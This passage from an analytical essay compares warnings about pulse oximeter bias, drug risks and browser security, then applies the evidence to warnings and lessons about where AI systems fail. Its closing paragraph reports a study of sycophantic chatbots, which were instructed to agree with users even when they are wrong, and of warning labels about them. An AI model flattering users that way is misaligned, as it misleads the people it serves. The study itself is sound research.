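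The FDA's advice to follow trends is more practical. A fall from 97% to 90% is a warning sign even if both numbers are slightly wrong. But a patient who has just arrived at an emergency department has no earlier readings to compare with. The devices that Martin and colleagues tested also read too low at high saturations and too high at low ones, so the display may show a smaller fall than the real one.

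The notice also tells patients at home to watch for other symptoms. The first on its list is bluish colouring of the face, lips or nails, which RAPS points out can be invisible on darker skin. *Systematic review of Apgar scores & cyanosis in Black, Asian, and ethnic minority infants* found that this colour change may also be harder to see in newborns with dark skin. Shortness of breath and confusion are better signs, although the FDA cautions that some patients with low oxygen have no symptoms.

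In a study described in JournalFeed's *Pulse Oximetry’s Color Bias*, oximeters used on fingers with poor blood flow missed low oxygen in 1.1% of cases on light skin, 8.2% on medium skin and 21.1% on dark skin. The FDA's notice lists poor circulation and skin pigmentation as separate factors. A warning that combined them could help nurses decide whom to check first by directing them to a smaller group with a much higher risk, such as patients with dark skin and cold hands.

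Nurses can also keep oxygen levels a little above the usual minimum to leave a margin for error. The review of newborns mentions this approach for Black premature babies. But *The accuracy of pulse oximetry in measuring oxygen saturation* notes that unnecessary oxygen can be harmful and delay discharge from hospital.

### Whether practice changed after 2021

The warning reached professional channels. ONS Voice, a nursing publication, passed on the FDA's advice, and the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses (2024) ran a webinar on the problem. It is less clear how many clinicians took in the warning.

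In *Awareness of Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry among Practicing Neonatologists* (2026), only 45% of 120 specialists in newborn care agreed that skin pigmentation biases oximeters. Fewer than half of those aware of the bias knew its direction, which suggests that under a quarter of all respondents knew both facts. Most said they did not manage babies with dark skin any differently. Emergency clinicians in an earlier survey had changed their practice more often.

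These surveys have no matching results from before the notice, so they cannot show what effect it had. Specialists who changed nothing may still have read the warning, and may reasonably have carried on as before because they had no better measurement available.

### Did the warning shift responsibility?

The notice gave clinicians several new tasks but did not require manufacturers to fix or retest anything. Critics can fairly argue that it moved responsibility for a faulty measurement from the companies that sell oximeters to the nurses who use them. Martin and colleagues write that healthcare providers are responsible for understanding how their device performs, which is hard for a nurse to do if the manufacturer has never published results by skin tone. They also call on manufacturers to test their devices thoroughly and release all performance data.

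In FDA's defence, the notice was only a first step, and better tests and devices followed. Pennic reported an accuracy figure of 1.6% across diverse skin tones for a new Philips sensor (*Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, July 2026). Medtronic has also announced an FDA-cleared processor designed to give more consistent readings across patients. But the notice may not have caused these improvements, since the 2020 study and the senators' request had already put pressure on FDA and manufacturers. The Philips figure also combines all skin tones, and Martin and colleagues found that such overall figures can hide differences between them.

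It was reasonable for FDA to warn clinicians before better devices existed, because otherwise they would have kept trusting readings that FDA knew could mislead them. But relying on the warning becomes harder to justify over time, and nearly six years later the stricter tests are still only a proposal.

Hospitals can do more about this problem than nurses can, because they choose which oximeters to buy. In the study by Martin and colleagues, the device that missed the fewest cases on dark skin missed 7.6%, while the worst device on light skin missed 26.9%. A hospital would have to weigh missed cases against false alarms, which were more common with devices that tended to read low, so it needs results for each model and skin tone. FDA's draft recommends that manufacturers put some of these results on the label, but does not require it.

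## Drug and browser warnings whose effects were measured

The surveys about pulse oximeters could not show what FDA's notice changed, but researchers have better records for two other kinds of warning. Insurers and pharmacies log prescriptions, so researchers can compare prescribing before and after FDA adds a boxed warning, the strongest warning on a US drug label. Web browsers can log whether each person who sees a security warning turns back or continues.

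### Forty-nine studies of drug warnings

*Impact of FDA Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina, 2011; published in a journal in 2012) reviews research on FDA's drug warnings. The reviewers went through 1,432 articles and kept 49 studies, of which 25 dealt with boxed warnings and about a third with antidepressants. They grouped the results by what FDA had asked doctors to do.

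| FDA's request to doctors | What happened |
|---|---|
| Monitor patients more closely | No large or lasting increase in monitoring, and repeating the request added little |
| Stop prescribing two drugs together | A gradual decline, mostly significant only after more than a year or repeated warnings |
| Avoid the drug in certain patients | Use fell among those patients, but also among others |
| Take care in general | Responses varied widely |

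When asked to monitor patients, doctors generally prescribed less of the drug and did little extra monitoring. One likely reason is that a doctor can decide against a drug in a moment, while monitoring takes appointments over several weeks.

Prescribing fell faster when another treatment was available, which supports the condition that a disclosure should leave its readers a better option. Doctors and patients were mostly unaware of the FDA's specific recommendations, but prescribing often changed anyway, so many of them may have learned that a drug was risky without learning what the FDA wanted them to do.

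Some of these studies probably overstate the effect of the warnings. If prescriptions were already falling by 5% a year, a simple before-and-after comparison would count the continuing decline as an effect of the warning. *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England*, a study of a warning about a bladder drug, notes that research that accounts for earlier trends tends to find smaller or more mixed effects.

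### Antidepressants and young people

In October 2003 the FDA announced that antidepressants might increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour in young people. It then commissioned a panel at Columbia University to re-examine reports from 23 trials without knowing which patients had taken the drug. *Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020) reports that the panel found the odds of suicidal thoughts or behaviour were 1.71 times as high on antidepressants as on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 2.77). Nobody in these trials died by suicide, but most of the trials excluded actively suicidal patients, and the researchers saw participants very regularly.

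The FDA issued a boxed warning on antidepressants for under-18s in October 2004 and extended it to adults under 25 in 2007. *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* quotes a relative risk of 1.95 for suicidal thoughts or behaviour from the agency's analysis. If 2% of young patients on placebo had such thoughts or behaviour, 3.9% of those on the drug would, or about two extra patients in every hundred.

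The FDA wanted doctors to keep prescribing antidepressants to young patients where appropriate and to watch those patients more closely. Doctors could easily tell which patients the warning covered because it depended on age. But in *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024) found only one sound study that had measured monitoring for suicidal thoughts and behaviour, and it showed no evidence that monitoring had increased. The reviewers urged caution about this result because so little research exists, as HMP Global Learning Network reports.

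Several studies in the same review found that young people received less mental health care after the warnings. *The FDA “Black Box” Warning on Antidepressant Suicide Risk in Young Adults*, a 2019 review critical of the warning, reports that prescriptions fell by nearly 50% and diagnoses of depression by almost 40%. FDA had expected more patients to have face-to-face psychotherapy instead, but psychotherapy did not increase. Many patients therefore seem to have lost drug treatment and received nothing in its place.

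Estimates of the fall in prescribing differ greatly. A 2007 study by Gibbons and colleagues reported a 22% drop in prescriptions for SSRIs, the most common type of antidepressant, while Spielmans and colleagues point out that a 2014 study by Lu and colleagues found that use changed by less than one percentage point. The figures differ partly because the first is a relative change and the second an absolute one. If the share of teenagers taking antidepressants falls from 2% to 1.5%, it drops by half a percentage point, which is 25% of the original share. The studies also covered different periods and age groups, and some did not account for the rapid growth in prescribing before the warnings.

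### Patients the warnings did not concern

Drug warnings about one group of patients often affect others. A US government summary of the 2012 review, *Many Federal drug risk alerts fail to achieve the recommended changes*, describes large decreases among the patients FDA was targeting and modest decreases among patients who were not at risk. A Japanese study, *Impact of class-level labelling change on prescriptions of antidepressants for adolescents*, notes that earlier research had found the same kind of spillover from the antidepressant warnings.

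A warning can have a large overall effect but no greater effect on the patients most at risk. Regulators in Australia and the UK linked the diabetes drug pioglitazone to bladder cancer and highlighted which patients were at higher risk. Mintzes, Roughead and colleagues, in *Pioglitazone use in Australia and the United Kingdom following drug safety advisories*, found that total use fell substantially in both countries. In the first 11 months, however, use did not fall more among higher-risk patients, so doctors appear to have acted on the general warning rather than the details about risk groups.

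Patients who unnecessarily avoid a drug lose its benefits. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration* (2019) reports a 38% decrease in the use of the stop-smoking drug varenicline in Medicaid, a public insurance programme. The study suggests that the decline in prescribing after the FDA's warnings may have harmed public health. Its projection of lives lost came from other groups of patients, so it shows that the harm is plausible but not how large it was.

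### The dispute over suicides

Critics argue that the antidepressant warnings led to deaths. Gibbons and colleagues observed that youth suicides in the US rose between 2003 and 2004 and attributed this to the warnings. Lu and colleagues found more poisonings with psychiatric drugs after the warnings, and used these as a stand-in for suicide attempts. In their 2024 review, Soumerai and colleagues kept the 11 of 34 studies that met their standards for reducing bias, and concluded that poisonings and suicide deaths increased markedly after care declined. Soumerai said that keeping the warnings "may result in more harms than benefits".

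Spielmans and colleagues defend the boxed warning. They argue that it came too late in 2004 to explain that year's rise in the suicide rate, and that the rate stayed almost flat in 2005, when Gibbons and colleagues had forecast a further rise. They also consider poisonings a poor measure of suicide attempts, and find it illogical that fewer prescriptions for psychiatric drugs would cause more poisonings with those drugs.

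Neither objection is conclusive. The FDA issued advisories in 2003, including the one in October, early enough to influence prescribing throughout 2004. The 2019 review also reports that use of sedatives and antipsychotics rose after the boxed warning, so patients may have had other drugs to overdose on. But Spielmans and colleagues are right that suicide rates change for many reasons, which also weakens their own observation that prescriptions and youth suicides later rose together. Even the 2019 review states that a rise in suicides alongside a fall in prescribing would not prove a connection.

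Pies (October 2026) concluded in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* that studies following individual patients point to a protective effect in adults and no increase in completed suicides among young people. These findings are reassuring about the drugs, but they do not measure the effect of the warning. They also do not contradict the trials, which found more suicidal thoughts and behaviour but recorded no deaths.

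The evidence that antidepressants raise the risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in some young people is stronger than the evidence that the warning led to deaths, because it comes from trials that randomly assigned patients to the drug or a placebo. FDA was therefore justified in telling doctors about the risk. But the best available studies suggest that doctors did not do what FDA wanted and that patients received less care, which is a serious failure whether or not anyone died as a result. *Duty to Warn*, a commentary on the paper of the same name by Spielmans and colleagues, takes a similar position. It accepts that prescribers should warn patients, but argues that most young patients benefit from the drugs and that prescribers need better training.

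The UK is now trying a different way of delivering the same information. On 15 October 2026 its medicines regulator, MHRA (2026), announced a boxed warning for patient leaflets that points readers to the information on suicidal thoughts. It also expects manufacturers to put a card in or on the box explaining how and when to get help. Patients and parents can read the card at home, where symptoms are likely to appear between appointments. MHRA says it does not want to discourage use, and FDA's supporters say the same of the US warning. MHRA should therefore measure how often doctors follow up with patients as well as how many prescriptions they write.

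### Twenty-five million browser warnings

Browser warnings appear when the user is making a decision, but drug labels rarely do. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded responses to 25,405,944 security warnings in Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox in mid-2013. The users had agreed to share data and were browsing normally. Each warning filled the page, but users could click through it to reach the site.

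Browsers show malware warnings for sites that may install harmful software and phishing warnings for fake sites that trick people into giving away passwords. SSL warnings appear when the browser cannot confirm that a connection is private and that the site is genuine.

| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% | Very rare |
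| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% | Very rare |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% | Common, often because a site is badly configured |

In real use, most people heeded five of the six warnings, a much better result than earlier laboratory studies had suggested. In one of those studies, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. The high click-through rate for Chrome's SSL warning is harder to interpret, because the researchers could not tell which warnings were false alarms, and clicking through a false alarm is the right decision.

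The two browsers also handled repeat visits differently. Suppose someone turns back from one suspect site but visits another nine times. Firefox remembered the exception after the first visit, so this person would see two warnings and click through one, a rate of 50%. Chrome warned every time, so the same person would see ten warnings and click through nine, a rate of 90%. Chrome also blocked access when certain important sites had SSL problems, so users had no decision to record. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers.

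Some of the results are consistent with warning fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they see more warnings. Chrome users clicked through the most common SSL error 82% of the time, and about half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds. They clicked through warnings about expired security certificates, a less common error, 57% of the time, and half of those clicks came within 2.7 seconds. This does not prove that frequency caused the difference. An expired certificate may be more surprising because it often appears on a site that used to work.

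Extra information behind a link had almost no effect because so few people opened it. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of SSL warnings, and nobody in the Firefox data opened the technical details. Technically skilled users were not necessarily more cautious. Firefox users on Linux, who are likely to be more technical than average, clicked through 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% on Windows, even though Linux offers no extra protection against phishing.

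### A redesign that changed behaviour more than understanding

Google tried to improve Chrome's SSL warning in 2014. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes the redesign, which was meant to help users understand the danger or, failing that, act safely. The redesign replaced a long paragraph about security certificates with one sentence explaining that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords. It also made the button for turning back bright blue and moved the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced".

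The researchers tested understanding by asking people whether ignoring the warning while checking email might give their computer malware or let a hacker read their email. The second answer is correct. The new text raised the share of correct answers from 37.7% to 49.2%, which is about what people would score by guessing. When asked what a hacker could see on a bank's website, only 18% chose bank statements, whichever text they had seen. Most thought everything on the list was at risk, including documents on their own computer.

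The researchers then gave different versions to Chrome users at random, with more than 4,000 warnings for each.

| Text | Design | Users who turned back |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, with a grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, with a yellow background | 53.3% |

The new text alone changed the share of users turning back by 1.2 percentage points, which could be chance. Adding the new design raised the share by another 26 points. No group saw the old text in the new design, so the clearer wording may still have helped once the design drew attention to the safe choice. When Google released the grey version to everyone, the share turning back rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty was probably not the main reason for the rise.

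The redesign encouraged people to turn back whether or not an attack was taking place. That is reasonable if turning back does little harm, but people who turn back from a badly configured government website they need lose access to it and gain no protection. The design also did not teach people to judge the next warning for themselves. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) reports a survey of more than 6,000 people when they encountered real warnings, and still lists poor understanding as an unsolved problem.

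### A warning that is right once in twenty times

A fairly accurate detector can produce frequent false alarms if the danger is rare. Suppose hospital software checks 10,000 prescriptions, 50 of which are dangerous. It flags 45 of the dangerous ones and 855 of the 9,950 safe ones. It classifies about nine in ten of each group correctly, but only 45 of its 900 alerts, or one in twenty, are for dangerous prescriptions.

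Doctors can quickly learn to ignore drug alerts when 95% of them are false, a problem known as alert fatigue. The chance that a doctor's first 20 alerts are all false is 0.95^20, or about 36%. A doctor who dismisses every alert will be right 95% of the time and will rarely see the consequences of being wrong.

An alert that is right once in twenty times can still be worth heeding. Responding is worthwhile when the chance that the alert is right, multiplied by the harm it could prevent, is greater than the burden of responding. For this alert, the harm has to be more than 20 times the burden. If checking an alert takes 30 seconds, a doctor spends ten minutes for each real danger found, which is well worth it to prevent a fatal drug interaction.

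The same reasoning helps explain what went wrong with the antidepressant warning. If 3.9% of young patients have suicidal thoughts or behaviour while taking the drug, a doctor has to follow up about 25 patients to find one who does. Phoning all 25 is worthwhile, but withholding an effective treatment from them may not be.

A detector that misses more dangers can prevent more harm if people heed its alerts more often. Suppose a stricter setting flags 35 dangerous prescriptions and 140 safe ones, so that one alert in five is right. If doctors heed 70% of these alerts, they avoid about 25 dangerous prescriptions. With the original setting, they would have to heed more than half of the 900 alerts to do as well. If fatigue led them to heed only a tenth, they would avoid four or five. These response rates are invented, and a developer would need to measure the real ones at each setting. Tesla faced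 the same choice with the chime that sounded in drizzle.

### Fewer warnings, shown earlier

Google has applied some of these lessons to sites that use HTTP, an older way of connecting that lets an attacker on the network read or change the data being sent. Chrome used to mark such pages "Not Secure" in the address bar. In *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (2026), DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues explain that people may not notice this mark and some insecure connections are too brief for it to appear. Worst of all, it appears only after the connection has exposed the user's data. Since October 2026, Chrome has asked for permission before connecting to these sites.

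Interrupting people in this way became practical only once insecure sites were rare. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS, the secure alternative, grew from 30–45% of page loads in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. Even so, a warning on every insecure page would have appeared about once every 50 page loads. Google therefore exempted private addresses, such as those of home routers, where attackers have fewer opportunities. It also asked the companies responsible for the most insecure traffic to switch to HTTPS, which removes both the danger and the warning.

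Oberoi (2026) reports in *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact* that Chrome also stops repeating the warning for sites the user has approved. An attacker could therefore later exploit a site that the user visits regularly without triggering another warning. In a trial before the change, half of users saw fewer than one warning a week and 95% saw fewer than three. The warnings were therefore rare, but showing whether rarity makes them more effective would require measuring the share of people who turn back.

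### Which features the evidence supports

A safe default has the strongest support, because Felt and colleagues tested their design in a randomized experiment on real users and saw a similar improvement after releasing it. It works best when one option is clearly safer and has few drawbacks.

Good evidence also supports interrupting people before they act. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study in which 60 people received fake shopping emails. Of those who saw a passive warning in Internet Explorer, 90% fell for the attack, compared with 45% of those who saw a warning that interrupted them. The groups were small, and the study does not separate the effects of interruption and timing. A notice that interrupts people too late would still be useless, as in the Tesla crashes.

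Specific wording helps mainly when it makes clear what to do. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* compares warnings from 2004 and 2009 about giving antipsychotic drugs to people with dementia in Scotland. The evidence of an effect was much stronger for the 2004 warning. The study links this to differences in how regulators designed and distributed the two warnings, and cites earlier findings that warnings work better when they state clearly what prescribers should do. More detail about the danger had little effect on Chrome users, and details about risk groups did not help doctors target their prescribing of pioglitazone.

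It is plausible, but less certain, that warnings work better when they are rare. The arithmetic shows why frequent false alarms would train people to ignore warnings, and Chrome users did click through common errors faster. But none of these studies randomly varied how often people saw the same warning.

### Using these results for AI

Developers can estimate in advance how often a warning about an AI failure class will be right. If the warning appears on every case in the class, that share is the error ratio divided by one plus the error ratio. Warnings would be right 80% of the time for the woodpecker class, which has an error ratio of 4, and about 12% of the time for the pulse oximeter readings, which have a ratio of 0.13. At a ratio of about 0.05, one warning in twenty would be right. A developer could interrupt users for classes with high ratios, like the woodpeckers, and at lower ratios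 interrupt them only for errors that do serious harm.

Safe defaults will carry over best to AI systems that take actions. For example, a coding tool that often fails on an old programming language could hold its changes until the user reviews and approves them. A chatbot has no equally obvious default, because the user may have nobody else to ask. A permanent disclaimer below its answers is most like the old "Not Secure" mark, which was easy to overlook.

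Malware warnings also have an advantage that few AI warnings share, which is that Google's list of dangerous sites has very few false entries. An AI developer often knows only that a type of question is risky, not which answers are wrong. Users then have to understand the warning well enough to judge each answer themselves, and the browser redesign was least successful at helping users understand the warning.

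A warning about one group of patients can also affect the care of others. A hospital told that a program misses skin cancer on dark skin might stop using it for everyone, even patients it would have helped, or might keep using it for everyone because the overall results look good. Developers should therefore count both the wrong answers users catch after a warning and the correct ones they reject. Companies that run AI products online can do this more easily than drug regulators, because they can show different warnings to users at random and check a sample of the answers. They need to compare users' decisions with the right answers, not just count how many users turned back after seeing a warning.

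## Experiments that teach people where an AI fails

Prescription records and browser logs show whether people responded to a warning, but rarely whether they were right to respond. In an experiment, researchers know the correct answer to every item, so they can count both the AI errors that people catch and the correct AI answers that they reject. In three studies, researchers taught people where a particular AI fails and then tested them. The teaching clearly raised people's overall accuracy in only one of these studies, on one of its two tasks.

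### Birds, satellite images and hotel reviews

Cabrera and colleagues tested their behaviour descriptions on 225 people recruited online in the US. Each person classified 30 items in one of three tasks. In every task, the simulated AI had the same accuracy as in the bird example given earlier, high on 20 ordinary items and low on two groups of five. A third of the participants worked without the AI, a third saw its answers, and a third saw its answers plus a description of its behaviour for each of the ten items where it was weak. A typical description was "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

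| Task | AI 40% accurate on | AI 20% accurate on | Accuracy with AI and descriptions, compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Reviews under 50 words | Reviews with more than three exclamation marks | Higher |
| Labelling satellite images | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses | No significant difference |
| Naming birds | Cactus and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers | Higher |

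The gain over working alone was between 6 and 22 percentage points for the reviews and between 0 and 16 for the birds (95% confidence intervals). But these people had both the AI's help and the descriptions, so isolating the effect of the descriptions requires comparing them with people who saw only the AI's answers. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between those two groups in any task. With about 25 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only gaps of roughly 0.8 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

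Descriptions clearly helped people correct the AI in only one of the six weak groups, the woodpeckers. People working alone could usually tell the two species apart. Those who saw only the AI's answer did significantly worse because they accepted wrong names, and adding the descriptions brought accuracy back up.

In the satellite task, there was little room for improvement because people were about 90% accurate without help and noticed the AI's mistakes by themselves. In the review task, people working alone were right only 56% of the time, barely better than guessing. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants knew the AI was probably wrong but not whether to override it. Yet a review could only be genuine or fake, so anyone who reversed the AI's verdict on the reviews with many exclamation marks would have been right four times out of five. The description gave an accuracy figure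 and left participants to work this out. An instruction to choose the opposite of the AI's answer might have helped them more.

Cabrera and colleagues report no significant difference in accuracy on ordinary items between people with and without descriptions, so a larger study is needed to test whether descriptions make people rely more on the AI for those items. The effect is plausible, because a user who knows where the errors are has less reason to doubt everything else. Descriptions did not change how much people said they trusted the AI.

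The experiment was also easier for participants than real use, because each description appeared on exactly the items it concerned. In real use, someone who has read about a failure class has to recognise it later, and mistakes in recognising it can cancel the benefit.

### When overriding the AI pays

Coverage and error ratio, the measures from Stringham and colleagues introduced earlier, help show how much a user can gain by overriding the AI.

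Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. One failure class contains 60 cases, of which the AI gets 30 wrong and 30 right. The class's coverage, or share of all the AI's errors, is 30 ÷ 100 = 0.30. Its error ratio, or wrong answers divided by right ones, is 30 ÷ 30 = 1.0.

A user who is 70% accurate without the AI now learns about the class. If this user recognises all 60 cases and answers them alone, they will make 18 errors instead of 30, which is 12 fewer. A less careful user with the same ability might recognise only half the class and mistakenly override the AI on 5% of the other 940 cases. On the 30 cases they recognise, they make 9 errors instead of the AI's 15, which is 6 fewer. On the 47 cases they override by mistake, they make about 14 errors instead of the AI's 3 or 4, which is 10 to 11 more.

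| What the user does | Errors in the class | Errors elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every AI answer | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Overrides the whole class and nothing else | 18 | 70 | 88 |
| Spots half the class and overrides 5% of the rest | 24 | 81 | 105 |

The less careful user ends up with about five more errors than someone who never heard of the failure class. Because the class is small, a user who spots half of it loses the whole benefit by mistakenly overriding just 3% of the other cases. A good description therefore has to make clear which cases fall outside the class.

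The AI's accuracy within a class is 1 ÷ (1 + error ratio), so overriding it helps only users who are more accurate than that. At an error ratio of 1.0 the user must be more than 50% accurate, and at 0.5 more than 67%. For the woodpeckers, with a ratio of 4, anyone more than 20% accurate would do better to ignore the AI. The calculation assumes that users are equally good at every case and have only their own judgement to rely on. A user who looks up the answer after being warned could do much better.

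### Finding weak regions and putting them into words

Cabrera and colleagues picked their weak groups by hand. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents IntegrAI, a method that finds and describes such groups automatically. It searches for groups of cases where people choose wrongly between the AI's answer and their own. These groups can differ from the AI's failure classes. If an AI is poor at night-time photographs but people already ignore it there, a lesson about them will not improve anything. The method can also find groups where people should rely on the AI more.

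The researchers first record how people answer without the AI and when they accept its answers. A separate model then converts each image or question into a long list of numbers, arranged so that similar items have similar lists. The lists work like coordinates, and a region consists of a centre, a radius and one piece of advice, which is either to use the AI's answer or to ignore it. The program looks for the region with the largest gain:

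gain = errors people make in the region now − errors they would make by following the advice

It also penalises regions that are very small or very large, and regions where the same advice would not suit most cases. Once it has found one region, it looks for the next.

Nobody can teach a region defined by coordinates, so the next step is to describe it in words. A language model receives captions of 15 images from inside the region and five from outside, and writes a description that separates the two sets. The program then finds the outside image that best fits this description and the inside image that fits it worst, adds both to the examples, and has the model try again. In one case the first description mentioned a highway at night in various kinds of weather but not that the road was empty, because captions mention cars only when there are some. Two rounds later the description read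 "driving on a clear and uncongested highway during the night in various weather conditions".

In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, participants had to describe the regions themselves after seeing examples. Only half described them correctly, and those who did performed significantly better, which is why the later study supplied the descriptions.

### Traffic lights and exam questions

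Mozannar and colleagues then built a lesson around each region. The learner answers one example while seeing the AI's answer, then finds out whether they and the AI were right. Next, the learner reads a description of the region, the advice, and how accurate people and the AI are in that region, and can browse more examples. The learner repeats any lessons they got wrong.

In one task, participants decided whether blurred photographs of roads showed a traffic light. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model. Each condition had about 50 people.

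| Condition | Road images | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| The same, after practice without descriptions | 80.4% | Not tested |
| The same, after full lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| The same, with advice on screen but no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| The same, with lessons and advice on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |

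On the road images, lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points compared with using the AI without them (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). People also took less time, 5.9 seconds per image instead of 7.8. Everyone in the study had already read a short card giving the AI's overall accuracy and its results for a few subgroups, such as 62% on images with one to four traffic lights. The lessons therefore provided a benefit beyond that of a document resembling a model card.

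It is less certain that the descriptions caused the improvement. One group practised on examples from weak regions found by a different method and received feedback, but no descriptions. It scored 80.4%, which was not significantly better than the score for using the AI without lessons. Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that practice alone was not enough. But the group with full lessons scored only 2.2 points higher. The standard errors of the two groups' scores were 1.4 and 1.3 points, so that gap could easily be chance.

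Advice on screen worked poorly, surprisingly, since Cabrera and colleagues had some success with on-screen descriptions. People who had taken the lessons pressed the button to use the AI's answer on 26% of road images without advice and 67% with it, but they were no more accurate with the advice. This is possibly because Cabrera and colleagues knew exactly which items belonged to each group, whereas a region found by a program may include many cases that the advice does not suit. On exam questions, advice without lessons seemed to lower accuracy by about five points, although this could be chance (p = 0.10 after correction).

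The lessons made no difference to accuracy on the exam questions, perhaps because participants did too poorly on their own to benefit from knowing where the AI was weak. They were right 53% of the time when working alone, so overriding GPT-3.5 would help only in subjects where its error ratio was above about 0.9. Mozannar and colleagues add that GPT-3.5's explanations often included a statement that it could not answer, so participants already had a warning when they needed it.

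### Teaching people to predict failures

Stringham and colleagues (December 2025) investigated three possible reasons the exam lessons had failed. GPT-3.5 might have had no failure classes worth teaching, IntegrAI might have described them badly, or accuracy might have been the wrong thing to measure.

They ruled out the first explanation, at least for the data they examined. They counted a class as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning at least one wrong answer in three. Two subjects among the exam's health questions met this threshold, and together they covered 36.7% of GPT-3.5's errors on health. On the school mathematics problems mentioned in the first section, five skills met it and covered 37.6% of the model's errors.

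The second explanation has some support. The researchers rated how well automatic descriptions matched subjects and skills they already knew to be weak, on a scale from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). IntegrAI's average scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.25. A much simpler method, which gave GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asked what they had in common, averaged up to 4.47, although it did worse on some sets. For abstract algebra, IntegrAI produced a description about "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", which a student could apply to almost any hard question.

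To test the third explanation, Stringham and colleagues ran a small user study with the exam questions and descriptions from the earlier trial. For each of 20 questions, 20 people said whether they would use the AI, would avoid it, or were uncertain. They did not have to answer the questions themselves. After a lesson on the AI's strengths and weaknesses, they judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 people improved, and the average improvement was large (Cohen's d = 0.88, p = 0.0009).

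However, results varied greatly by subject:

| Subject of the question | Correct predictions before the lesson | After |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Elementary mathematics | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| No description applies | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| High-school computer science | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Anatomy | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| High-school statistics | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Machine learning | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.64 | 0.12 |

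The lesson helped most when a description named the subject. The subjects with lower scores had no description of their own, and people seem to have applied one meant for something else. For example, after learning that the AI does well on sociology, they expected it to fail on only three questions about moral scenarios, down from 16 before the lesson. They also seem to have stretched a warning about mathematics to cover machine learning. This is the careless overriding from the worked example, here with real descriptions. Some figures rest on few answers, so the exact size of each drop is unreliable, but the pattern is plausible.

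We can't tell how much of the overall gain came from people simply thinking again, because everyone judged the same questions twice and there was no control group. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, recruited after a pilot in which only two of six online workers seemed to understand the task. People without graduate training in computer science gained more (20 points, against 11), which suggests that ordinary users could benefit, but the groups were tiny. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and a current model would fail on different and probably rarer questions.

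The scoring may also have inflated the result. Five questions matched none of the descriptions, and the correct response to them was "uncertain". Before the lesson, nobody could have known which questions these were. If they made up a quarter of each person's 20 questions and counted towards the total, the rise from 0.00 to 0.63 on these questions would by itself add about 16 percentage points, which is about as large as the whole average improvement.

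Stringham and colleagues are right that predicting failure and avoiding it are different skills, and that measuring only accuracy can hide what people have learned. But better predictions help a deployer only if they lead to better outcomes, for instance because users pass doubtful cases to an expert. The study gave participants no comparable way to act on their predictions.

### Disclaimers on chatbots

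Most chatbot users get no lesson, only a line such as "AI can make mistakes" near the text box. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared such a disclaimer with fuller information in a preregistered experiment with 500 people. Participants given the fuller information read cards on the risks of language models. Some cards covered general risks and others covered risks in health use, and some also explained how the models produce errors. All participants then viewed five prepared health conversations with a chatbot, on topics such as diabetes and loneliness.

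People who read the cards trusted chatbots less for health information (d = −0.45), and cards about health lowered trust further. But they did not become more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. People who already knew more about AI were more confident about this, and those who dislike analytical thinking were less confident. The cards also changed how people weighed chatbots against a web search for medical questions, but people still preferred chatbots for emotional companionship.

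All of these results are self-reported, and Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether anyone made a better decision. Lower confidence can be a sensible response to learning that a tool is less reliable than it seemed, so the lack of an increase does not prove that the cards failed.

A larger experiment looked beyond trust, although it too relied on self-reports. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users even when they are wrong. They asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot they had instructed to side with the user. Some participants saw no label, while others saw a banner throughout the chat. One version of the banner stated that the chatbot was AI, and another that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".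 A third added to this warning that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

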